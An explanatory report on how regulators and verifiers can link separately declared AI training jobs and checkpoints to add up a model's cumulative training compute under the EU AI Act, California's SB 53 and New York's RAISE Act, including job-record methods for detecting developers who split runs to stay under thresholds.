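# Linking separately declared training jobs to add up a model's total compute

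## Training jobs, checkpoints and the problem of adding them up

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It roughly predicts how capable the model will be, and since 2023 governments have used it to identify models that deserve closer attention. Once a model's training compute passes a set threshold, its developer takes on duties such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities.

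Such a rule requires a total, which is hard to find because developers rarely train a large model in one uninterrupted run. They train it in pieces, on different sets of chips and sometimes with different cloud companies, and each piece after the first starts from a file that the previous one saved. A *training job* is one of these pieces: a continuous use of a set of chips to train a model, declared or recorded as a unit. Whoever checks the total has to establish which jobs belong to the same model.

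### What a training job leaves behind

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the model processes one batch of text after another, and after each batch the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. Each of these updates is called a step.

The training program periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights, usually with whatever else it needs to continue from that step. Most of this additional data is optimizer state. The optimizer is the procedure that decides how much to change each weight, and the usual kind, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent corrections and one of their squares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights at about 840 gigabytes, which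 works out to three four-byte numbers per weight (the weight and its two averages). According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), developers cannot drop the averages to save space because training needs them to restart successfully.

The program also has to know where it was in the data, or it would read the same documents twice. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpoint software of the Chinese company ByteDance. The software saves the state of the component that feeds in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the step number, and the schedule that sets the size of each weight update. *CropCop* (2026), a small project that trained a plant-health classifier on a free platform with limited session lengths, saved more, including a fingerprint of the configuration so that a resumed session could not become a different experiment unnoticed.

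A checkpoint isn't tied to the chips that produced it. During the training of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, a desktop machine copied the newest checkpoint, about 33 gigabytes, off the rented server about every two hours. After training, the server shut down permanently once the final checkpoint and run records were safe. The developers still had the checkpoint and could have copied it anywhere.

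### How a second job carries on from the first

A second job loads the file and continues training from the next step. It can use different chips, a different number of them, or chips of another make. Large models are split across many chips, each holding a slice, and older software could load the slices only into the same arrangement that had saved them. Wan and colleagues store each slice with a description of where it belongs in the whole model, so a run saved from eight chips can resume on six.

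*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes how a robotics team trained its model for 130,000 steps on a single Nvidia B300 chip, then for another 70,000 steps on eight H200 chips, keeping to the same schedule throughout. The team calls this one run, but a cloud company's log might well show two jobs. The run also started from an earlier checkpoint, which dated from 2025.

A different organisation can run the second job. AI2, an American research institute, publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo 2 models, including the optimizer state. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) ran the next stage of training from the step 1,907,359 checkpoint. Following AI2's own configuration, it reset the step counter and the data position to zero. Anyone who looked only at that counter would miss nearly two million earlier steps.

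Sometimes a developer needs only the weights, which are enough to start a new kind of training with a fresh optimizer. *LLMTailor* (2026) points out, though, that a file without optimizer state cannot restore the original run. With or without that state, the second job starts from everything the model learned in the first.

### Why ordinary developers do this all the time

Meta's training of its Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). Figures in *PHOENIX* (2026) put the gap between failures at roughly 18 minutes on about 100,000 chips. *PHOENIX* also gives 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or about 33 minutes, as a common interval between checkpoints, so failures on the largest clusters happen more often than checkpoints. Failures affect smaller runs less but still interrupt them.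 On 504 chips, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counted 23 abnormal endings, which lost an average of about an hour of training each.

Developers recover an interrupted training run by restarting it from a saved checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training phase in four stages, each continuing from the end of the previous one. During this phase the developers resumed 30 times from the latest checkpoint and three times from an earlier one, discarding up to 1,249 steps of work. A log that opened a new entry at each resumption would list more than 30 jobs for one model.

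Developers also split training on purpose, because different stages call for different data and different numbers of chips. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical sequence for an open-weight model. Pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of general text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. Two shorter stages then taught the model to handle longer documents. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, took about four more weeks on about 10,500 chips. During reinforcement learning, the company ran its trainer in five successive arrangements of chips without losing any training state. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, follows the same pattern of loading a checkpoint, training and saving another.

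Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases in which an interrupted pretraining run resumed on a new arrangement of chips, and 13,080 in which a checkpoint passed from one stage of training to another. A further 19,844 loads served only to test a model. The figures leave out restarts on an unchanged arrangement, so the true number of continuations was higher. Because thousands of legitimate jobs start from another job's checkpoint, anyone enforcing a compute threshold can't treat this as a sign of evasion.

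A model's *lineage* links such jobs together by recording which checkpoints the model came from, back to its random starting weights. The checkpoint that a job starts from is the *parent*, and the resulting model is the *derived model*. The *declared parent* is the one the developer names, whether or not anybody has checked the claim.

Even honest developers can lose track of how their checkpoints are related. In the experiments for *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026), the rented chips froze when the account ran out of money, and some of the side runs reused the same checkpoint filenames each time they resumed. The filenames were therefore useless for showing which checkpoint came from which, and the researchers had to reconstruct the lineage of those runs from the step number stored inside each file.

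### The vocabulary of checking

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, warns against confusing FLOP with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. A common estimate for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23.4 billion of them on any given token, and its pretraining processed 23.8 trillion tokens. By this estimate, its pretraining took 6 x 23.4 billion x 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. *Cumulative compute* is the sum of the operations spent on a model and on everything in its lineage that must be counted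 under a given rule.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a duty applies to a model. Heim stresses that it works as a filter for further scrutiny and does not by itself settle how dangerous a model is. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute. An American executive order, since revoked by President Trump, used 10^26. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU also counts activities such as fine-tuning. Exactly what to include in the sum is a separate legal question.

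Writing on this subject usually calls the two sides the prover and the verifier, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) does. The prover trains models and has to show that it complies, and the verifier checks. The prover may be a company and the verifier its government, or both may be states that have signed an agreement. Shavit assumes that the prover is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still appear to comply. The verifier therefore needs a good chance of catching cheating, but does not have to make it impossible.

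A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. If a developer hands over the hash of a checkpoint today, a verifier can confirm next year that a file is that checkpoint, without having held the weights in the meantime. An early proposal, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), put the checkpoints of a whole run into a tree of hashes, so that a verifier could later choose two of them and examine the steps between. However, hashes can only match identical files. When the *Agaram 2.5B* developers converted a checkpoint to another file format, the converted model picked the same most likely next token at every position they compared. A person would consider it the same model, but the two files would have completely different hashes.

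Attestation addresses who computed the hash. A chip with this feature holds a secret key and signs a statement of what software or data it has measured, so a developer cannot simply type in a convenient value. In Shavit's design, signed software on each chip would hash the slice of the model in the chip's memory at random moments and keep the result for the verifier. A prover with unlimited access to a chip in its own building can break these protections, so Shavit adds physical inspections of a random sample of chips, reasoning that such tampering leaves damage an inspector would find.

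### Four jobs and one threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model in four jobs of 4 x 10^24 FLOP each, and the threshold is 10^25.

| Job | Starts from | Compute of this job (FLOP) | Cumulative compute at its end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | random weights | 4 x 10^24 | 4 x 10^24 |
| B | A's checkpoint | 4 x 10^24 | 8 x 10^24 |
| C | B's checkpoint | 4 x 10^24 | 1.2 x 10^25 |
| D | C's checkpoint | 4 x 10^24 | 1.6 x 10^25 |

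No single job reaches half the threshold, but the model passes it halfway through job C and finishes 60 per cent above it. The job sizes are realistic. Each is a little larger than Beam's pretraining and would take about 26 days on Beam's 6,144 chips at the same pace, so the whole sequence would fit into three and a half months.

A developer who wanted to dodge the rule would hardly need to change anything technical. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call the practice compute structuring, after the trick of breaking a large bank transfer into sums too small to report. Of the forms they consider, they judge the sequence of jobs the most straightforward and the most economically feasible, since the training stays almost the same and only the logistics change: a new account or a new cloud company for each job. (They also treat jobs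 that run side by side and exchange updates, which leave a different trail.)

The prover can also stay under the threshold by lying about a single link, even if it reports every job and every FLOP correctly, but it has to be the right link. Denying the link between B and C splits one model of 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP into two apparently unrelated models of 8 x 10^24, both under the threshold. Denying the link between A and B does not work, because B, C and D still add up to 1.2 x 10^25, which is over the threshold. Denying the link between C and D does not work either, because C's own total is already too high.

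### Three questions for the verifier

A verifier needs to know whether job B started from job A's output, how much compute each job used, and whether any ancestor is missing from the record to arrive at 1.6 x 10^25. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

The second difficulty is measurement. Reflection AI's estimate of six operations per weight omits part of the calculation, and the company puts the omitted part at about 2 per cent of the pretraining total. Reinforcement learning is harder to tally, because for every chip that trained Beam in that stage, between four and five others generated the attempts it learned from, and a rule has to specify whether their work counts. These difficulties are real, but an error of a few per cent seldom decides a case, whereas losing one job from the example removes a quarter of the total.

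For the first question, the verifier has job B and A's checkpoint, or its hash, and looks for a match. The third question is harder because it concerns a job the verifier may not know about. Every link from A to D might check out even if A itself started from the output of an earlier, undeclared job. Shavit describes this form of cheating, in which a prover reports one long run as several short ones and claims that each was "initialized" where the previous one ended. His remedy is to require every run to begin from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can then regenerate the starting weights, and if they match, no training came before them.

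The lineage of job D therefore consists of three confirmed links and one confirmed random start. The discussion below covers the first and third questions, which are about lineage, and the second only where its answer affects a link.

Evidence that links training jobs ranges from job records to the finished models. Job records show who used which chips and for how long, and don't involve the weights. Training transcripts, which contain a run's settings, data and intermediate checkpoints, give a fuller account, but the prover supplies them. Hashes recorded by attested hardware can identify which file went into a job and which came out. A verifier can also re-run a short piece of training to check whether it produces the result the prover claims. If no trustworthy record survives, a verifier can compare two models' weights or, if the weights are unavailable, their answers to the same questions.

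## What rules on cumulative compute tell a developer to count

The example of jobs A to D assumed that every job counts in full, but that depends on the rule. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, which a developer could read narrowly or broadly. In a single project, a developer may use an older model to write training examples, test a dozen versions and average the weights of two of them. A total that includes all of these steps can be far larger than the compute of the final training run.

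The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, include an annex on how to count compute. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its own enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

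The EU amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated by its research service, attributes the amendment to problems such as missing technical standards and describes later deadlines for high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the European Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without a new law, but it had not committed to doing so. In late August 2026, the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 guidelines.

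### What the Commission counts

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and puts it in a class of models "with systemic risk". The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

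For ordinary general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, it counts more. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because training methods change so fast, but it gives examples of compute that counts and compute that doesn't.

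| Compute spent on | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's weights, from pretraining to fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merged in, averaged or used as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
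| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Research and failed experiments that contributed only lessons for the people involved | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The third row matters most for linking jobs. Paragraph 121 of the guidelines covers any model that a provider creates by "integrating pre-existing model weights", such as by weight initialisation. A job that starts from another job's checkpoint fits this description. A provider that reports only job D therefore omits three-quarters of the compute the Commission expects it to count, whether or not the provider regards D as a new model.

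Synthetic data means training examples that a model generated. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the provider needed all of them to find the 10. If a data-generation experiment fails and the provider discards all the results, that compute does not count. The rule is less clear for a project that discards 99.9 per cent of its output.

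Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. The wording covers any synthetic data that is publicly accessible, so a provider that published its own dataset could apparently leave the compute used to generate it out of the total.

The same reasoning helps with reinforcement learning, where Reflection AI used far more chips to generate Beam's attempts than to train on them. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, but the attempts are model-written data that the company trained on, so the compute used to generate them appears to count unless the company published them. The exclusion for auxiliary models would cover at least the training of a reward model that judged such attempts.

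In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute the teacher used to generate private data for the student. Suppose a teacher took 5 x 10^25 FLOP to train and 5 x 10^23 to generate private data, and a student with random starting weights then took 8 x 10^24 to train. The student's total is 8.5 x 10^24, which is under the threshold. If the developer had instead loaded the teacher's weights and continued training with the same 8 x 10^24, the total would be 5.8 x 10^25.

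The Commission calls the teacher a "parent model", but the student inherits none of its weights, so it is not a parent in the lineage. Excluding the teacher's training spares the verifier from tracing every model whose answers shaped the training data, because the Commission's total follows the weights from one checkpoint to the next. It also leaves a large source of capability out of the total. The exclusion applies even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. It presumably does not override paragraph 121, so if the student also started from the teacher's weights, the teacher's training would count for that reason.

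*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Heim and three colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting compute by default. Under such a rule, a developer needs a reason to exclude an item, and compute used in a new training method counts from the start. The study is external advice, not the Commission's position, but the general rule in the guidelines has much the same effect. The exceptions are the exclusions in the table, which the Commission expects to revise as technology evolves.

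### How accurate the number has to be

A provider can estimate compute from the chips it used or from the design of the model. The chip-based formula is C = N x L x H x U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the share of that speed the chips actually reached. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At 3 x 10^14 operations per second and 50 per cent use, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes partway through, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

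The other method for large language models is the common estimate of six operations per weight per token. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision.

The methods can disagree about work that a developer abandoned, such as the steps that the K2-Horizon team discarded when it went back to an earlier checkpoint. A count of chip-hours includes those steps unless the provider subtracts them, while an estimate from the tokens used to train the final weights leaves them out. The annex does not specify which is right. One argument for leaving them out is that the final model does not descend from the weights they produced. The amount of discarded compute is usually small.

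The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. An omitted job can fall within that margin. In the four-job example, a provider that left out one job would report 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP, and the true total would be 33 per cent higher, just outside the margin. With five equal jobs, the true total would be only 25 per cent higher than the report. The margin is meant for honest estimation error and does not excuse a provider who knowingly omits a job. Even so, a verifier with an independent estimate of the total could not tell from a 25 per cent gap whether the provider had estimated badly or hidden a job, and would have to examine the jobs themselves.

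The notification that a provider sends to the Commission would not help much with linking training jobs. It should give the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines do not ask the provider to list its jobs or identify the checkpoint each one started from. For those details, the Commission would have to use its separate powers to request information and evaluate models.

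A provider should estimate the total before pretraining begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. A developer that planned jobs A to D from the start would have to notify before A started. One that planned only A and B, and later decided to add C, would have two weeks from that decision to notify. If the estimate is under the threshold, the provider should keep monitoring the model's compute for as long as the model exists.

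### When somebody else continues the training

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pretraining run. Anything the same provider, or a contractor on its behalf, later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after release. Moving each job to a new cloud company, as in compute structuring, therefore makes no legal difference.

The European Commission treats another company that modifies the model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The threshold is relative because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall well below it. A company that crosses the threshold has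 to document only its own changes and the new data, unless the original was a model with systemic risk. In that case, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute trained the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is about 3.3 x 10^22, a third of the 10^23 at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A modifier who knows that a model without systemic risk took 8 x 10^24 FLOP can therefore add nearly 2.7 x 10^24 before becoming a provider, about 80 times as much as one who can't find out the original figure.

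The one-third rule can also leave a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 x 10^24 FLOP, and an unconnected company continues the training with another 2.5 x 10^24. The cumulative total is 1.05 x 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the second company added only 31 per cent of the original compute, so by the rule of thumb it is not a provider, and the first company's own model is still under the threshold. This can happen when the original model used between 7.5 x 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the largest total that could go unreported after one modification is just over 1.3 x 10^25.

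A third company could then continue from the second company's checkpoint. The guidelines do not specify whether the "original model" would be the first release or the already modified version, and the choice affects how much compute the third company may add. The one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission reserves the right to judge each case separately and could decide that a modifier below one-third had still changed the model significantly. If the companies were acting for one another, their work would count as a single provider's.

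### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and has a much shorter rule on what counts toward it. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this total as cumulative compute.

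New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment copied California's definition almost word for word. The amendment also removed a clause covering any model a developer derived from a frontier model through distillation, so New York, like the EU, has no rule that counts a teacher model's compute toward its student's total.

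The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A foundation model is New York's equivalent of a general-purpose model. The Act does not define a training run, but this hardly matters for a chain of jobs by one developer. If jobs A to D are one run, they all count as the original run. If the developer treats them as four runs, B, C and D still count, as modifications it applied to a preceding model.

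The Act differs from the EU's rules when the jobs belong to different companies. Its duties apply to a frontier developer, meaning a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. If a company takes a published model trained with 9 x 10^25 operations and adds 2 x 10^25, the finished model's total is 1.1 x 10^26, but the company has used less than a fifth of that. On the natural reading, it is not a frontier developer, although the original publisher would have been one if it had done the extra training itself. So a verifier in New York has to establish who ran each job as well as which checkpoint the job started from.

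A developer could try to exploit this by dividing the jobs among its subsidiaries. The Act blocks the obvious version of this tactic because it defines a person to include any group acting in concert. However, it gives the state little information for checking the jobs. The transparency report that a developer publishes for each new frontier model covers matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but has no field for compute or the parent model. Large developers also file a disclosure statement naming the company, its address, its owners and its contacts. The office that receives these statements may ask for more information, which could in principle include a list of jobs.

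Before SB 53, California considered a stricter rule for modified models. According to a State Assembly analysis, an earlier bill would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 x 10^25 operations. This threshold is an absolute amount, so unlike the Commission's one-third rule, it can be applied without knowing how much compute the original model took.

Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data, merging or weight averaging. "Other material modifications" might include a merge, but the wording refers to one original run and one preceding model, while a merged model can have two of each.

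### Adding up a lineage

The counting rules can be written as one sum. Take each checkpoint in the lineage as a point, and draw an arrow from every parent to each model derived from it. Let c(m) be the compute that a developer spent on making model m from its parents, including any synthetic data that the rule counts. Then the cumulative compute of m is

C(m) = c(m) + the sum of c(a) over every distinct ancestor a of m.

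An ancestor of m is any checkpoint from which a path of arrows leads to m. For a chain such as A to D, the formula adds 4 x 10^24 four times, giving 1.6 x 10^25. Adding each new job to its parent's running total gives the same result.

When a model has two parents that share an ancestor, adding the parents' running totals counts the ancestor's compute twice. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 x 10^24 FLOP, continues training one copy on computer code and another on scientific papers, and then averages the weights of the two copies.

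| Model | Own compute (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 x 10^24 | 6 x 10^24 |
| Code branch | 2 x 10^24 | 8 x 10^24 |
| Science branch | 3 x 10^24 | 9 x 10^24 |
| Merged model | close to zero | 1.1 x 10^25 |

Averaging takes only a few operations per weight, so the merge adds almost no compute. Training the base took 6 x 10^24 FLOP and training the two branches took a further 2 and 3 x 10^24, so the merged model's total is 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP. Adding the two branches' cumulative totals would give 1.7 x 10^25, because that counts the base twice.

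Both answers are over the EU threshold, so here the mistake would change the reported figure but not the developer's duties. If the branches had added only 0.5 x 10^24 and 1 x 10^24 FLOP to the same base, the mistake would change the duties too, because the correct total would be 7.5 x 10^24, under the threshold, while adding the branch totals would give 1.35 x 10^25. The error grows with the number of models in the merge. If a developer averaged the last five checkpoints of a single run of 8 x 10^24 FLOP and added their totals, it would report roughly 4 x 10^25, about five times the compute the model took.

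The Commission's annex does not address double counting. Paragraph 121 requires a provider to include the compute that trained the combined weights, and it specifically mentions weight averaging, but it does not explain what to do when those weights have a common origin. The definitions in California and New York do not address this either. Counting each ancestor once is the more natural reading, since the AI Act refers to computation used for a model's training and the developer used the base's computation only once. The averaging example supports this reading, because multiplying a run's compute by the number of its saved copies would not give a useful measure. But none of these texts states this rule, so a provider that reported 1.1 x 10^25 would be relying on its own interpretation.

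A related uncertainty is how to count branches that a developer never merges. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one pretraining run as a single model. Taken literally, this makes the code branch and the science branch the same model even if the developer releases them separately. Their combined compute would then be 1.1 x 10^25, although neither branch's own total exceeds 9 x 10^24. The formula counts each branch separately, which fits the idea that compute indicates what a particular set of weights can do. The Commission acknowledges that merging and similar techniques make it hard to say where one model ends, and its broad definition serves mainly to keep the provider's duties in force through every stage of development. The Commission does not discuss how the definition affects the sum.

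A dishonest developer can lower the total for a chain of models by denying a link. If each ancestor is counted once, it can also lower the total for a merged model by inventing a shared ancestor. For example, if a developer trains two models separately from random weights, using 5 x 10^24 and 6 x 10^24 FLOP, and then merges them, the correct total is 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP. If the developer falsely claims that both models were trained from a common base that took 4 x 10^24 FLOP, that base is counted only once and the total drops to 7 x 10^24 FLOP. A verifier therefore needs evidence that an ancestor is really shared before deducting it, just as it needs evidence that two jobs the developer calls unrelated really are. Detecting that a model is a merge is a separate technical problem.

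## Evidence from job records: summing jobs without seeing the weights

Cloud companies already keep job records, at least for billing, so these records are the easiest evidence to get about a chain of jobs. Seferis and Fist developed a method that uses them to detect compute structuring, and concluded that detection is probably feasible.

### What cloud companies would have to do

The method rests on five assumptions:

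- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.
- Cloud companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without looking at the customer's code or data.
- They can check who their customers are.
- They can share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator, using identifiers in place of names.
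- Developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

The time limit matters because Seferis and Fist only try to slow evasion down. They count the method as a success if an evader needs three years or more, since other developers will have moved well ahead by then.

Much of the record-keeping is already in place. Customers specify the hardware and duration when they reserve chips, and cloud companies monitor traffic and energy to look after their equipment. The main gap is in sharing reports. Seferis and Fist see the obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure.

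The limit of ten companies applies only to whole training runs, but a developer splits a run so that no piece is that large. More companies can host a quarter of a run than a whole one, and the reporting scheme would have to include all of them.

A cloud company may not see a customer's training jobs separately. *LLMPrism* (2025), which describes a tool for diagnosing slow training, explains that the operator of a training platform sees only the machines each customer rents, and a customer can run several jobs on them. The tool infers the jobs from network traffic, since only chips working on the same job exchange data. The traffic shows which chips worked together in a given minute, but not which weights file they loaded at the start.

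### Sorting the jobs and adding them up

In the first of Seferis and Fist's two algorithms, the cloud company sorts jobs by whether they could be training. If the customer declares a job as training, the company accepts that. Otherwise, it checks the job's total compute, its speed in FLOP/s, and the bandwidth between its machines against a cutoff for each. Bandwidth is high in training because the chips constantly exchange updates. A job above all three cutoffs counts as "training", a job above one or two as "potentially training", and a job below all three as "non-training".

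The compute cutoff has to be far below the legal threshold, because each job may be only part of a model's training. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a cutoff of 10^24. The same proportion gives 10^23 for the EU's threshold of 10^25. Seferis and Fist set the speed cutoff so low that anyone who stays under it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in three years takes about 10^17 FLOP/s.

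Jobs A to D each use 4 x 10^24 FLOP in 26 days, or about 1.8 x 10^18 FLOP/s, on one cluster with fast connections. Each exceeds all three cutoffs, so the company classifies it as training even if the customer declares something else.

In the second algorithm, the company looks at one customer's possible training jobs. For every period of time, it adds up the compute of the jobs that ran one after another and any parallel jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. It flags the customer for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold or the combined speed exceeds the speed cutoff.

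If the company counts only total compute, the running sum in the example passes 10^25 when it adds job C. The published algorithm lists only jobs that are running or waiting to run. Because the list includes waiting jobs, the company can flag the customer before C begins. But jobs A and B may have finished by the time the developer submits C, so the company would have to keep completed jobs on the list for 18 months or more to count them.

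Cutting the run into smaller pieces would not help the developer much. If it split the same training into 1,000 jobs, each would use 1.6 x 10^22 FLOP, below the compute cutoff, and last about two and a half hours. Each would still run at 1.8 x 10^18 FLOP/s, so the company would classify it as possible training and include it in the sum. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help either, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the compute, speed and bandwidth that training needs. Their claim about sequential jobs therefore depends on the company first recognising each job as possible training.

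This algorithm would raise false alarms. It flags a customer who exceeds either the speed threshold or the total-compute threshold, and the speed threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s equals only about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. It would therefore flag almost anybody who rents more than that, even for an afternoon. Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to a missed training run, and they expect the burden to be tolerable because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but far more companies can afford a hundred chips. Requiring both conditions would reduce the false alarms, but the algorithm would still flag customers who train several modest models.

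The method's rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown. Seferis and Fist offer reasoning but no experiment, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training.

### What the sum leaves out

The second algorithm groups jobs by customer and time, so it would give the same total whether job B started from job A's checkpoint or from random weights. The table applies the total-compute test to four situations.

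| Situation | Total from the job records (FLOP) | Flagged? | Largest model's cumulative compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer runs the chain A to D | 1.6 x 10^25 | Yes | 1.6 x 10^25 |
| One customer trains four unrelated models of 4 x 10^24 | 1.6 x 10^25 | Yes | 4 x 10^24 |
| One customer runs A and B, another runs C and D | 8 x 10^24 for each | No | 1.6 x 10^25 |
| One customer adds 4 x 10^24 to a published model of 8 x 10^24 | 4 x 10^24 | No | 1.2 x 10^25 |

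An inspector would need other evidence to learn that the customer with four unrelated models has done nothing wrong. A large developer trains several models a year, so its total would nearly always be over the threshold. Flagging it would give the inspector no new information, and the inspector would still have to work out which jobs trained the same model.

The hand-over between two customers is more serious, because the method misses it. Identity checks might reveal that one company opened both accounts, but if the accounts belong to separate companies, the records give no reason to add their compute together. The method builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and six colleagues, which describes spotting a run split across one cloud company's own data centres as relatively straightforward for that company. Spotting a run split across several cloud companies is much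 harder, because they would have to share information about their clients, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law.

A hand-over does leave one trace, because the second customer has to upload the checkpoint and cloud companies record how much data enters and leaves. Seferis and Fist use data exchange only to connect parallel jobs, but a company could also look for a large file that left one account shortly before a file of the same size entered another. This would be a weak clue, because the checkpoint could easily go unnoticed among the training data. A checkpoint for a model of Beam's size, with optimizer state, would be about 6 terabytes, whereas its pretraining text would take up about 95 terabytes at four bytes per token. Honest developers also make such transfers as backups, as the *Agaram 2.5B* team did. A transfer is therefore not suspicious in itself, although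 Seferis and Fist suggest that a normal training run should exchange no data with the outside world.

The sum misses the compute already spent on the published model in the last row because it starts from zero for every customer. Seferis and Fist treat the head start from today's open models as negligible because they assume dangerous abilities might appear at around 100 times current compute. That may be reasonable for the danger they have in mind, but for a fixed legal threshold, the head start can be most of the total.

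### Parallel jobs

The method is stronger in principle for parallel jobs, because the data they exchange physically connects them. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it fails if the jobs can train almost independently. They considered this unlikely at frontier scale because the experiments they knew of were about a thousand times smaller, and because even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave a detectable amount.

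Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is less confident. He simulated training spread over many small sites with ordinary internet connections and found that the traffic could be too light and irregular for a monitor to pick out. This result weakens the case for relying on traffic monitoring, though it comes from a simulation. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 x 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold, and some of the efficiency estimates come from much smaller experiments. Rahman puts more trust in registers of chips, whistleblowers and limits on unregistered hardware.

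### Knowing the customer

Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who really owns an account so that criminals can't spread money across several names. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and his co-authors discuss a version for cloud companies, which would identify customers above a certain amount of compute and record their owners and what they use it for. Under a scheme the United States proposed in 2024, American cloud companies would have had to identify foreign customers and report transactions that could result in the training of certain large models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024).

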